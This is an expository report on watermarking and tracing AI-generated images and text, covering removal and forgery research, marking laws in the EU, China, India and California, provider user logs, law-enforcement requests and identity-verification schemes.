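Better AI makes the assumptions easier to meet. Bistroń and Piotrowski observe that AI-based attacks grow stronger as image models improve, without any extra effort by the attacker. Providers can improve their watermarks too, but they can't add the new ones to images they have already distributed.

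Someone who owns a model good enough to rework a picture without spoiling it could often have used that model to make the picture. Removing a mark is therefore mainly worthwhile when the system that added it can do something that systems without marking can't.

### Traces of removal

Removing a watermark may leave other detectable traces in the file. Goonatilake and Ateniese tested six removal methods of four types. They trained a detector to recognise the output of each method, using a pool of about 158,000 photographs, artworks and AI pictures. Every detector caught at least 99% of the processed pictures at a target false positive rate of 1%. A single detector trained for all six methods caught 97.6%.

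They then checked 750 pictures from five of the methods, and one met all three requirements: the watermark was gone, the picture was close enough to the original, and the new detector missed it.

Current tools for removing watermarks leave traces that detectors can find, which is probably the best argument against dismissing watermarks as soon as somebody breaks them. But the detectors were trained on examples from the same removal methods they were looking for, and they may miss a method that nobody has studied yet. Goonatilake and Ateniese also prove that, under idealised assumptions, a watermark can be removed without any trace.

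False positives are a problem here too, for the same reason as with filters. If somebody has removed the watermark from only one picture in a thousand, about nine in ten flags would be false positives. A flag would therefore justify only a closer look at the picture.

A trace of removal is also of limited use for accountability, because it doesn't show which company's system made the picture. An investigator without a suspect still doesn't know whose user log to ask for. If there is already a suspect, the trace could be useful evidence, since it suggests that somebody had something to hide.

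### Forged marks

Forged marks can harm innocent people. A forged watermark makes an ordinary photograph look AI-generated, and a company can be blamed for a picture its system never made. If marks identify users, a forger could lead the police to suspect someone else.

Researchers have forged several image watermarks. Zhu and colleagues found that an attacker with one marked picture could make unmarked pictures pass as marked. The detector separated these forgeries from ordinary unmarked pictures almost perfectly, with a score close to 1.0, so it mistook nearly all the forgeries for marked pictures, with high confidence.

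A low false positive rate does not protect against forgery, because it measures only how often a detector flags unmarked pictures by accident. A court told that the chance of a false match is one in a million would still need to know whether anybody had a motive to fake the match.

There is a trade-off between resistance to removal and resistance to forgery. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, explains why this happens with text. A robust watermark survives changes to a few words, but those changes can reverse the meaning of a paragraph, and the watermark will then attribute the new meaning to the provider. Anyone can delete a digital signature, but forging one requires the signing key.

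Liu and colleagues describe the same conflict for pictures. Most detectors compare a single score with a threshold. Removal lowers the score and forgery raises it, so a provider that lowers the threshold to catch damaged watermarks will also accept more forgeries. Their own system distinguishes the two attacks by measuring the direction in which a picture deviates from what the key predicts. Its accuracy was up to 99.0% under removal attacks and 96.3% under forgery. At 96.3%, roughly one judgment in 27 is wrong, which is too many if somebody's liberty depends on the result.

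The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* (2024) warned that propagandists could add AI marks to slightly edited pictures of real events so that the public would dismiss them as fake. This would work better the more people trust marks. The photographer may also find it hard to correct the mistake, since *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when their work is wrongly labeled as AI-generated.

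### Using a watermark and a signed record together

Watermarks and signed records have opposite weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. This worked in the upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, where OpenAI's files started with both and kept the SynthID watermark after the platforms stripped the metadata.

How much a second mark helps depends on why the first one failed. Suppose a signed record survives in 20% of cases and a watermark in 90%, and the two fail independently. At least one then survives in 1 − (0.8 × 0.1), or 92%, of cases, which is hardly better than the watermark alone. The record's main advantage is the extra detail it holds. Checking for a valid signature also adds practically no false positives, because nobody produces one by accident, whereas a second watermark detector would add some.

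The failures also won't be independent if somebody is causing them, because an attacker who knows that a file has two marks will attack both. Puccetti adds that combining them doesn't fully prevent forgery, because somebody can delete the signature, alter the text and leave the watermark in place, so that the altered version still appears genuine. A platform could prevent this by not trusting a watermark without a signature, but then it would have to ignore most of the marked files on the internet, which have lost their signatures without any tampering.

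### Models that add no mark

All these measurements start with marked content, but a person who runs an open-weight model on his own computer can produce content without a mark. A trivial change to the program was enough to switch off Stable Diffusion's watermark, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Council found no technique that was guaranteed to survive once other developers had adapted a model.

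Some research suggests that a watermark built into the model's parameters can survive moderate editing of the output. But the user can retrain the model, which Puccetti describes as an additional challenge for marking, since one person can do it with relatively little data.

The operator of a nudification site has no reason to leave a watermark in its images, so better watermarks from Google or OpenAI will not help a woman whose picture went through such a site. The Council on Foreign Relations also noted in 2024 that there was little evidence that watermarks work well when a model alters part of an existing photograph, as these sites do.

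Closed models can also produce unmarked output. In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues found a visible logo but no machine-readable mark in files from the video company Luma. The EU's marking duty did not apply to older systems until 2 December 2026, so the test came too early to show whether the law closes such gaps.

### Casual users and determined offenders

Most people probably never try to remove a mark, since they have no reason to and many don't know it exists. In these cases, the mark only has to survive ordinary handling. A good watermark in a picture usually does, but a signed record is usually lost when the picture passes through a social network. Somebody who makes a fake on a whim with a mainstream generator and posts it straight away will often leave a usable watermark in it.

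Text watermarks are less reliable even with casual users, because people commonly ask a second chatbot to rephrase text. A student who does this to improve the style may remove the watermark unintentionally.

A determined offender can use a removal tool or choose a model that doesn't watermark its output. Watermarks still slow him down somewhat and may leave traces that can be used against him later. The Council on Foreign Relations called them a minimal deterrent for sophisticated adversaries, and little of the newer evidence contradicts that assessment.

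The worked example of deterrence assumed that half of all marks or logs remain usable, which gave a 2.4% chance that an abuse ends in a sanction. But the share that survives can differ widely between groups of abusers. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 abusers are casual and 90% of their marks survive, while the other 300 take precautions and only 5% of their marks survive. Investigators could then use 645 of the 1,000 marks, and the overall chance of a sanction would be 3.1%. The chance would be 4.3% for the casual abusers and 0.24%, or about one in 400, for the careful ones. If the abuse is worth $100 to each of them, deterring the casual abusers would take a penalty of about $2,300, and deterring the careful ones would take more than $41,000.

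A more durable watermark would only slightly raise the chance of a sanction for the first group, since most of their marks already survive. If all of them survived, the chance would rise from 4.3% to 4.8%. Investigators would gain more from working detectors and from platforms that keep the signed record when they strip it from the public copy.

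## What marking laws require in the EU, China, India and California

Many companies now add both a watermark and a signed record to images, and some don't let the public use their text detectors. Both practices closely match EU rules. China, India and California also have marking laws, and the four jurisdictions differ most on how much a mark should help people find the person who made the content.

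### Marks from providers, labels from deployers

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate sound, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The mark can be invisible, in which case people can read it only with a detector. IP STARS, a guide to intellectual property lawyers, asks how often people actually check content with one.

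The duty also covers companies that don't train models. Conventus Law, a legal news site, warns that a business can become a provider by building a branded writing or image tool around somebody else's model. Providers outside the EU also have to comply if people use the output inside it, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. But source code is exempt, and so is output that only machines read.

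Article 50(4) covers visible labels and requires deployers to disclose a deepfake no later than when somebody first sees or hears it. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. "Existing" includes things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of an invented street may count. Deployers must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless somebody has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, and takes editorial responsibility for it.

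According to the Commission, private users have no such duty, even if they spread deepfakes on social media. They become deployers only if the activity is professional, for instance because they regularly earn money from it. National law sometimes covers private users. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) notes that French criminal law punishes people who share AI-made content showing an identifiable person without that person's consent, unless the artificial origin is obvious or disclosed. France has a separate offence for sexual deepfakes.

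### Two layers for most content

Article 50 lets providers choose the technique. The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which six independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 June 2026, is much more specific. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign commit to its mandatory measures, and regulators check them against those measures. A company that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance another way and may get more requests for information.

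About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July and 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Grok's developer, xAI, is not on the list.

Signatories to the Code have to combine signed, time-stamped metadata with a hidden watermark, on the assumption that no single kind of mark yet has all the qualities the Act demands. The rule applies to images, sound, video and text inside a file such as a PDF. Text in a chat window has no file to hold metadata, so a watermark is enough. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that such text needs no mark at all if it is shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and many scam messages are shorter than that.

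A provider may also keep fingerprints or logs of its output. A fingerprint is a short description of a picture or text, which the provider stores and later compares with a suspicious copy. Nobody can strip it from the file because the provider stores it separately. The Code's first draft required fingerprinting or logging "where necessary", but the final version makes both optional, so offenders may be harder to trace.

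The Code encourages but does not require signatories to name the AI system, the company and the time in the signed metadata. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, had complained that the second draft gave no privacy guidance for this metadata, and it expected companies to disagree about what counts as personal data. Under the final text, which IPTC quotes, signatories who add such details must leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it, in which case they must follow data protection law.

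### How regulators would judge a mark

The Act requires marking and detection to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains how the Commission's guidelines and the Code interpret each word, and Gleiss Lutz's *New EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* adds some of the tests.

| Quality | Meaning | What a signatory has to show |
|---|---|---|
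| Effective | The detector finds the mark, and people can tell that AI was involved | People can get the result and understand it |
| Reliable | The detector distinguishes AI content from other content | Accuracy on unaltered content, and how it varies with length, size and subject |
| Robust | It still does so when conditions vary | Performance after mirroring, file conversion or a screenshot, and resistance to attacks |
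| Interoperable | Different companies' marks and detectors work together | Standard metadata now, and a shared solution for watermarks by 2 February 2027 |

None of these definitions sets a minimum detection rate, and the Act requires the four qualities only "as far as this is technically feasible", considering the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. OpenAI's text watermark could therefore comply if nobody else can do much better, even though its detector usually misses the watermark once somebody has changed a quarter of the words. If independent tests show that a competitor's watermark is clearly tougher, a regulator could ask why OpenAI's does not match it. The standard rises as the best available techniques improve, as it does for the safeguards that the EU ban requires.

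Signatories have to test their marks before release and regularly afterwards. Gleiss Lutz says signing creates no formal presumption of compliance, so a regulator can still find that a signatory broke the law. DLA Piper adds that someone suing a company over unmarked content could use the Code as evidence of what good practice required.

Providers had little time to study the official guidelines before their duties began on 2 August. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) approved the guidelines' content on 20 July, but they would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages. The translations were on the Commission's website by 5 November, according to its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page, so providers of older systems could read them before their own deadline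 of 2 December.

### Who may use the detectors

Signatories must offer a way to detect their marks, normally free of charge. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make excessive requests, but never regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers or independent researchers. For text in a chat window, where detection is less reliable, a provider may restrict the detector to verified experts. This exception lets Anthropic and OpenAI keep their text detectors off the public web. On request, a signatory must also supply a digitally signed copy of a detection result, which could be useful in court.

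By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make it unnecessary to try one company's watermark detector after another. Freshfields describes four ways to do so:

1. A standard interface sends each query to the right detector.
2. A publicly readable signpost in the content shows which detector to use.
3. A group of signatories runs one detector for everybody's marks.
4. Another solution achieves something comparable.

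Open detectors, such as Mistral's public text checker, also help people who want to remove marks. In *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Paul Friedl calls this a detection dilemma. He criticises the Code for restricting access only to text detectors, although determined offenders have most to gain from convincing pictures, sound and video. But if only verified experts could use picture detectors, a woman who finds a fake nude of herself would have to rely on one of them to check it. Public access seems worth the risk for pictures, since researchers have found ways to remove marks without using the provider's detector.

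### The burden on honest users

The EU rule requires marking the work of many people who have done nothing wrong, such as the analyst in Bologa's example, who writes in her second language. The guidelines exempt systems that correct her grammar or spelling, but not ones that substantially rewrite her text. Orrick reads the guidelines as giving no exemption for translation either, so the marking requirement would also apply if she drafted a report in Polish and had a chatbot translate it.

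The boundary between exempt and non-exempt edits is no clearer for pictures. Orrick's summary lists converting a picture between colour and black and white in both categories.

The analyst doesn't have to tell anyone that she used AI if she writes privately or takes editorial responsibility for the text. The harm comes from readers who treat a watermark as proof of cheating. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 300 entirely and translated or rephrased another 1,500 that students had written themselves. If the watermark detector flags 80% of both groups and wrongly flags 1% of the remaining 8,200, it flags about 1,520 essays. Only 240 of those, or 16%, are entirely AI-written. Most of the flagged essays do contain AI-generated text, so a more accurate detector would not solve the problem.

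Some critics also say that watermarks make writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters set the 200-token threshold after discussing it with major providers (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Google's large test of user ratings is consistent with her claim about quality.

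Broadcasters have a different complaint. The EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026) warned that the draft definition of a deepfake would lead to "systematic over-labelling of trusted media content". The final guidelines let deployers consider what the audience expects, so ordinary special effects in a film are unlikely to need a label. This helps film studios more than newsrooms, because news viewers expect pictures to be authentic.

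The main reply to these critics is that readers need a common signal. DLA Piper compares the Code's marks to hallmarks on silver, which are useful because each symbol means the same thing no matter who stamped it. If translations were exempt, a propagandist could get an unmarked article by generating it in one language and having AI translate it into another. Exempting only honest users would require the software to identify them.

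That is a good reason to mark the analyst's translation, but not to treat the mark as evidence against her. Under the Code, a label indicates origin, not trustworthiness. A more detailed signal would be fairer. The Code's first draft would have required deployers to distinguish "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content in visible labels, but the final version dropped that requirement. Signed metadata can still record the difference, while the text watermarks now in use only indicate that a system chose the words.

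Friedl thinks the EU has also paid too little attention to malicious users, who can avoid marks. He wants large providers to help build forensic detectors, which look for traces of AI generation without needing a mark. The Code makes such help optional. He concedes that these detectors are unreliable today, so for now they could only supplement marks.

### China's visible labels and user records

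China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a binding national standard. The Regulatory Review's *To Prompt a Butterfly. On the Traceability of AI-Generated Creations* places them in a series of Chinese rules on what the government calls "deep synthesis". Providers must put a hidden label in the file's metadata. The label must state that the content is AI-generated and give the provider's name or code and a reference number. Many kinds of content also need a label that people can see or hear.

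Friedl's Verfassungsblog article points out that China, unlike the EU, also gives duties to platforms and ordinary users. A platform must check for the hidden label and tell viewers what it finds. If the label is missing but the platform detects signs of AI, it must mark the post as suspected AI content. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. These rules address a weakness in the EU's AI Act, which does not stop a social network from discarding signed records.

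Article 9 of the measures allows a provider to supply content without the visible label if a user asks for it. To do so, the provider must make clear in its user agreement that the user is then responsible for labelling, and must keep logs for at least six months, including information about who received the content. The provider must still add the hidden label.

This clause makes the choice between informing viewers and tracing users unusually explicit. A film studio can get a picture without a caption across it, but the provider records who asked for it. The provider has to keep that log only for a limited time, so if a victim finds the picture after seven months, the log may already have been deleted.

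China also forbids individuals and companies to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide labels, or to supply tools for doing so. The measures set no penalty of their own and refer to other laws for punishment.

### India's labels and three-hour takedowns

In February 2026, India amended its rules for internet intermediaries, which include social networks and online services where people create content. The changes applied from 20 February. The rules cover realistic synthetic images, sound and video, but not routine editing in good faith or most ordinary AI-written text.

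A service that lets people make such content must give it a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier. The identifier points to the service's computer system and does not name the user. The service may not let users remove either the label or the metadata. Large social networks must also ask users whether a post is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label synthetic posts.

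In addition to these marks, India requires services that generate content to take reasonable technical measures to prevent unlawful material, such as child sexual abuse images, sexual images of people who have not consented, and forged documents.

An intermediary now has three hours to remove unlawful content after a court or government order, down from 36, and two hours to act on complaints about intimate images and some kinds of impersonation, down from 24. Britain and the United States allow 48 hours for intimate images. The two-hour deadline can greatly limit how many people see a fake nude, but an employee with three hours to judge a political video will probably remove it if in doubt. An intermediary that ignores the rules also risks losing its protection from liability for what users post, which gives it another reason to remove too much.

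The rules also require services to warn users that abuse may have personal consequences. A service may suspend the account and, where the law allows, disclose the offender's identity to the victim.

### California's public detectors

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users or visitors. It applies to images, sound and video but not to text. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure in the content with the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer users the option of a visible label, which somebody who wants to deceive viewers can decline.

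Every covered provider must offer the public a free detector. The detector may show information about the system but must not reveal personal information about the creator. Someone checking a picture could therefore learn which model made it and when, but not who asked for it.

A 2025 amendment moved the Act's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's duties began. It also requires large platforms, from 1 January 2027, to look for standard provenance records, show users what the records contain and stop knowingly stripping them. Duties for makers of cameras and similar devices begin in 2028. If platforms comply, the change could do more to preserve signed metadata than any new marking technique, because most of these records are lost when files are uploaded.

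A provider that breaks the Act faces a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million, far less than the EU's maximum fine. A company that licenses a model must keep its marking function, and the provider must withdraw the licence within 96 hours of learning that the company has disabled it. The Act does not punish an ordinary user who removes a mark from a picture.

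State laws like this one face some legal risk. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The same month, xAI sued over a different California law, which requires developers to publish information about their training data, arguing in part that the state was forcing it to speak. A company could make the same argument against compulsory marks. But American courts usually accept a duty to disclose plain facts more readily than a ban on making certain images, so the Transparency Act should be easier to defend than Minnesota's ban on nudification tools.

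### Which laws lead to a person

None of the four laws requires a mark to contain the user's name.

| Question | EU | China | India | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark or label? | Providers mark; deployers label deepfakes and some text | Providers, platforms and users | Services that generate content; large social networks | Large providers; platforms get related duties in 2027 |
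| What does the mark identify? | AI origin; naming the system and company is optional | The provider and the item | The service's computer system | The company, model, time and item |
| Who may read it? | The public for most content; experts only for some text | Platforms must read it and inform viewers | Viewers see the label; platforms check posts | The public, through free detectors |
| What happens to somebody who removes it? | Signatories' terms forbid removal, so a user may lose the account | The measures forbid it; other laws set the penalty | Services must prevent removal | No penalty for ordinary users; a licensee can lose its licence |

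The EU's marking duty mainly informs viewers. Its marks can lead an investigator to the company whose system produced the content, but Article 50 does not require that company to know who requested it. Signatories of the Code promise not to sell or advertise tools for removing marks, but this promise does not bind removal services that have not signed.

California's marks are more useful to an investigator, even though the state designed them mainly for the public. A provider could use the time and unique identifier in a mark to find a single entry in its user log, but the Act does not require providers to keep such a log.

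China and India do the most to identify offenders. China's hidden label names the provider, and Article 9 requires the provider to keep a record of the recipient when it supplies content without a visible label. India expects services to identify some offenders and may let victims learn their names, but a service can disclose only the information it has. If the offender's account uses a false name and a disposable email address, the victim may learn little that she couldn't already see on the screen.

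## Linking an output to a person through accounts, logs and identity checks

A mark may narrow the search for the maker of a fake nude to one company, but that company may have millions of users.

### From a picture to an account to a name

The user log is the most direct way to find the right account. If the log includes outputs, the provider can search it for the suspicious text or picture and see which account received it. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) uses a complete record of this kind, called a ledger, as the standard for judging other methods, because only text in the ledger came from the model.

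Searching a provider's records for a matching output works best for long text, because two users will hardly ever receive the same 300-word answer, while many may receive the same one-line birthday greeting. The search may fail if somebody has reworded the text, and it will fail if the provider has deleted the record. For pictures, the provider needs fingerprints that still match after somebody has cropped or compressed the copy.

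The next step is to link the account to a person. A name typed into a form does not prove who the user is. Payment details are better evidence, because banks usually check their customers' identities. X limited Grok's image tool to paying users after a scandal over its use to undress people in photographs. An internet (IP) address leads to whoever pays for the connection, which a whole household often shares. The strongest evidence is a document check, in which users photograph a passport or identity card and often their own face.

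Signed metadata can also include the name of a file's creator. A news photographer may want her name there so that editors can verify her work, but someone making a fake nude will leave his out. A provider could add every customer's name automatically, but then anyone who received a file could see the name.

### Giving every user a different watermark

A watermark can contain a hidden account number that only the provider can look up. *PURA* (2026) describes a text watermark designed to show who generated a passage, when, and with which version of the model.

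A service with ten million users needs at least 24 bits to give each user a different number, since 23 bits allow only about 8.4 million numbers and 24 allow about 16.8 million. Any extra information needs more bits. Li and colleagues prove that identifying the user and carrying a further message draw on the same limited capacity.

Fitting the number in is easier than avoiding false matches. In effect, the detector compares a text with every user's number, and each comparison is another opportunity for coincidence. If an unmarked text matches any particular user with probability p, and there are N users, then

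expected innocent matches = N · p

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^N (if the comparisons are independent)

With ten million users, a false match rate of one in a million per user would match each unmarked text to about ten innocent people on average, and practically every unmarked text would match somebody. Reducing the average to 0.001 requires a rate of one in ten billion per user. Even then, a provider that checked 10,000 unmarked texts would expect about ten false matches. *Spread them Apart* (2025) derives a similar limit for pictures.

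Such a low rate requires much longer texts. In the earlier green-list example, where 65% of the words were green, an average marked text needs about 60 words to reach the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. If each user has a separate green-list key, a false positive rate of one in ten billion requires a z-score of about 6.4, which an average marked text reaches at about 450 words. If somebody then changes a quarter of the words at random, the text needs to be about 1,400 words long. Better designs could work with shorter texts, since Li and colleagues' formula gives a theoretical minimum of 23 tokens for varied, unedited prose.

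Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, measured how the number of possible users affects false positives, using a small open-weight model. In the common method they tested, the detector finds the best-matching user and calls the text watermarked if the match is good enough. Increasing the number of possible users from 20 to 2,000 raised the share of unmarked texts flagged from 17.8% to 29.5%. They then used some of the words only to show that a text was watermarked and the rest to identify the user, and required both signals. With 2,000 possible users, this reduced false positives to 9.5%, though the system gave the right overall answer slightly less often (68.9%, down from 72.1%).

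A false positive rate of 9.5% is still far too high to justify accusing anyone. Fu and Russell tuned their thresholds on sample texts instead of fixing a very low false positive rate in advance, so a provider could lower the rate by accepting more missed watermarks. But the provider would struggle to check a claimed rate of one in ten billion, because that would take tens of billions of unmarked texts, so it would have to rely on theory. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) found in large experiments that thresholds based on earlier theory produced far more false positives than predicted at low rates.

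Users can also work together to interfere with detection by combining text from several accounts. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a defence based on special codes, which under the right conditions lets the provider identify at least one of these users. The codes grow slowly as users are added, but the provider must still check users one by one to trace a text.

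User-level watermarks are much better for checking existing suspects than for finding new ones. If the police already have five suspects and the false match rate is one in a million, the chance of accidentally matching an innocent suspect is only five in a million. That figure doesn't account for forged watermarks. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025), which presents a watermark that can carry user numbers, advises against treating detection as the only evidence in high-stakes cases.

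### How a court order turns a log into a name

In the United States, the police can usually get a user's name, email address and payment details with a subpoena, a legal demand that often needs no judge's approval. OpenAI requires a search warrant, which a judge has to approve, for prompts and answers. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that American law on stored communications requires a warrant for this material anyway. She finds xAI's policy more ambiguous, because the company accepts "a subpoena, court order, or warrant" without specifying which is needed for each type of data.

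OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires police to identify the account unambiguously, which is a problem when they have only a picture and are trying to find the account. If they ask in time, OpenAI will preserve data for 90 days and can extend that by another 90. It normally tells the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids it. Police in Germany who want a German user's records generally have to go through Irish legal process, because OpenAI's Irish company serves users in the EU.

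A victim who sues has a harder time getting account data. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil demands for American user data only through courts in California, and warns that it may be unable to find an account from a name, IP address, street address or phone number alone. A woman who knows who made a fake of her may therefore also need that person's email address.

In 2025, the police used a warrant to request something close to a search of everybody's ChatGPT conversations for a particular output. Forbes called it the first known federal warrant to OpenAI for user data. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, describes how the administrator of several child abuse sites told an undercover agent about his ChatGPT conversations and copied parts of the answers into their chat. The warrant quoted these excerpts, and OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet of data.

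Pfefferkorn thought this search was acceptable because the prompts and answers were distinctive enough to point to one account. A demand for everybody who had asked for a picture of a certain politician would expose many innocent people. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court decided in *Chatrie* that police conduct a search under the Constitution when they obtain location data on phones that were near a crime (UNC School of Government, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). Searches through everybody's prompts raise a similar problem, but Pfefferkorn predicted before the ruling that lawyers would keep arguing about how it applies to AI.

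### Cases in which providers' records helped

In the 2025 case, agents seem to have identified the suspect without OpenAI's log. According to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, they believed they already knew who he was because he had told the undercover agent about his work for a military base, his weight and his hope of joining the armed forces. The ChatGPT records could still help confirm that they had the right man.

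Provider records were more important in a Pennsylvania case from June 2026. xAI's automated system flagged 37 image files that somebody had uploaded or shared through Grok over ten days in April. The company reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports, which forwarded seven reports to local detectives. According to WPXI, the detectives traced the account's email and IP addresses to subscriber records for a 66-year-old man's home. CBS News' *Pennsylvania man used X's Grok chatbot to create more than 30 images* reports that they then searched the house and found the flagged account on his phone. Prosecutors charged him with several felonies. The charges don't establish his guilt, but the records led detectives from an account to a named suspect within weeks.

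Charges in the same county in 2025 drew on reports from Twitter and OpenAI, according to Central Bucks News' *Hilltown Township Child Porn Arrest*. In August 2026, police in Nashville arrested a man after reports from Google and SpaceXAI, as Grok's developer is now called. SpaceXAI had reported that an account connected to him uploaded 153 abuse files to Grok. A police spokesperson told the Nashville Banner that the images behind the initial charges were not AI-generated (*Recent Nashville arrests highlight AI's role in online child sexual exploitation*, 2026).

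These cases began when the companies noticed illegal files on their own services, not when someone found a picture online and followed a watermark back to its maker. American law also requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material that they discover, but not fake nudes of adults. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself has to persuade the police to start with the image and trace it to its maker.

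OpenAI's figures show how much more often it reports users than the police ask about them:

| OpenAI | July–December 2024 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government requests for account details | 57 | 620 |
| Government requests for prompts, answers or files | 13 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 1 | 28 |

Government requests to OpenAI for data rose from 71 to 794 in 18 months. OpenAI disclosed data in 54 of the 71 earlier cases. In the first half of 2026, it also sent the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children 126,597 reports, or about 160 for every government request, according to its *Trust & transparency*. OpenAI says several reports can concern the same user or file, so the number of people reported may be lower. The figures don't show how many reports led to an arrest.

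### Fewer restrictions for users who prove who they are

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for a government ID before they could use some of its advanced models through its API. In 2026, AI companies set tighter limits on who could use models that are good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In June, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the American government's request, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026).

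OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is more open. It relaxes some of the safeguards for security specialists whom the company has vetted. OpenAI's overview of the programme describes three levels:

| Level | Safeguards | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | Reviewing and repairing code |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | More precise, so that they block less legitimate work | Analysing malicious software and confirming flaws |
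| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Built for specialised work, with stronger identity and account checks | Writing attack code and testing systems with the owner's permission |

The programme addresses a problem that a better filter can't solve. A request for code that breaks into a server may look exactly the same whether it comes from a burglar or from a consultant whom the server's owner has hired. Knowing who the user is supplies some of the missing information. (This would help less with nude images, because a user's passport doesn't show whether the woman in the photograph has agreed.)

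Trusted access therefore combines prevention with accountability. Unidentified users get the strict filter, while users who have identified themselves get a looser one because the provider can find them if they abuse it. OpenAI does not automatically exempt these users from data storage, and it forbids them to share or resell their access. Individuals must also pass a government ID check and sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, a cryptographic key that is much harder to steal or lend than a password. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gives the passkey deadline as 1 September 2026, while OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber common issues and troubleshooting* gives 1 October. Members who don't comply lose the extra access but can keep using ChatGPT.

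The earlier worked example of deterrence gave an abuser a 2.4% chance of a sanction. Suppose instead that the provider logs everything, that 90% of the records remain usable, that 95% of those lead to a person, and that somebody sanctions 60% of the people identified. The chance is then

1 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.513

or about 51%. An abuse worth $100 would need a penalty of only about $195 to deter it, and losing access to a tool that someone needs for work could easily cost more than that. The weak point is that somebody first has to notice the abuse. If a vetted user writes attack code and uses it months later from another computer, the victim may have no idea that an AI system was involved.

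China applies identity checks to ordinary users too. Since January 2023, its deep synthesis rules have required providers to verify users' real identities, for example by mobile phone number or identity card, before letting them publish content through the service. Chinese phone companies have to register their customers' real names, so a phone number can be traced to a person.

### What happened when South Korea required real names

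From July 2007, South Korea required websites with more than 300,000 visitors a day to check users' identities, usually against their national registration numbers, before letting them post comments. Users could still post under a nickname, so other readers didn't know who they were, but the authorities could find out. A verified account at an AI company works in much the same way. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 visitors, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153.

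The most favourable evidence comes from Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*. They compared the share of posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the rule began, with the same period of 2006 as a baseline. On a political forum where people used nicknames, the share fell from 5.16% to 3.71%, whereas in 2006 it had risen from 5.95% to 6.68% over the same weeks. On a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, swearing hardly changed.

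A fall of more than a quarter is worthwhile, but it is less clear whose behaviour changed. The paper's abstract attributes the fall to frequent posters, while its analysis of individual users found that occasional posters improved and frequent ones got worse. Most large sites already checked identities at sign-up before 2007. The rule may therefore have made many existing users more aware that the police could find them, without making them easier to find.

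Other evidence is less favorable to the rule. A study by the country's communications regulator found that it reduced malicious comments by only 0.9%, according to Poynter (2012). Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, examined 13,219 comments on 26 news sites during the election campaign of April 2012. By then the government had announced the end of the rule, and many sites had stopped checking identities. Abusive comments made up 18.1% of comments on sites that still checked and 11.5% on sites that did not.

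Identity checks probably didn't make people ruder. Only five of the 26 sites still used them, and heavy commenters wrote 48% of the comments on those sites, compared with 21% elsewhere. The difference in rudeness remained after Cho and Kwon adjusted for how much each person wrote, but they had to assume that the sites otherwise differed only at random, which is a strong assumption with only five sites. Still, if identity checks strongly deterred rudeness, the effect should have been visible in these figures.

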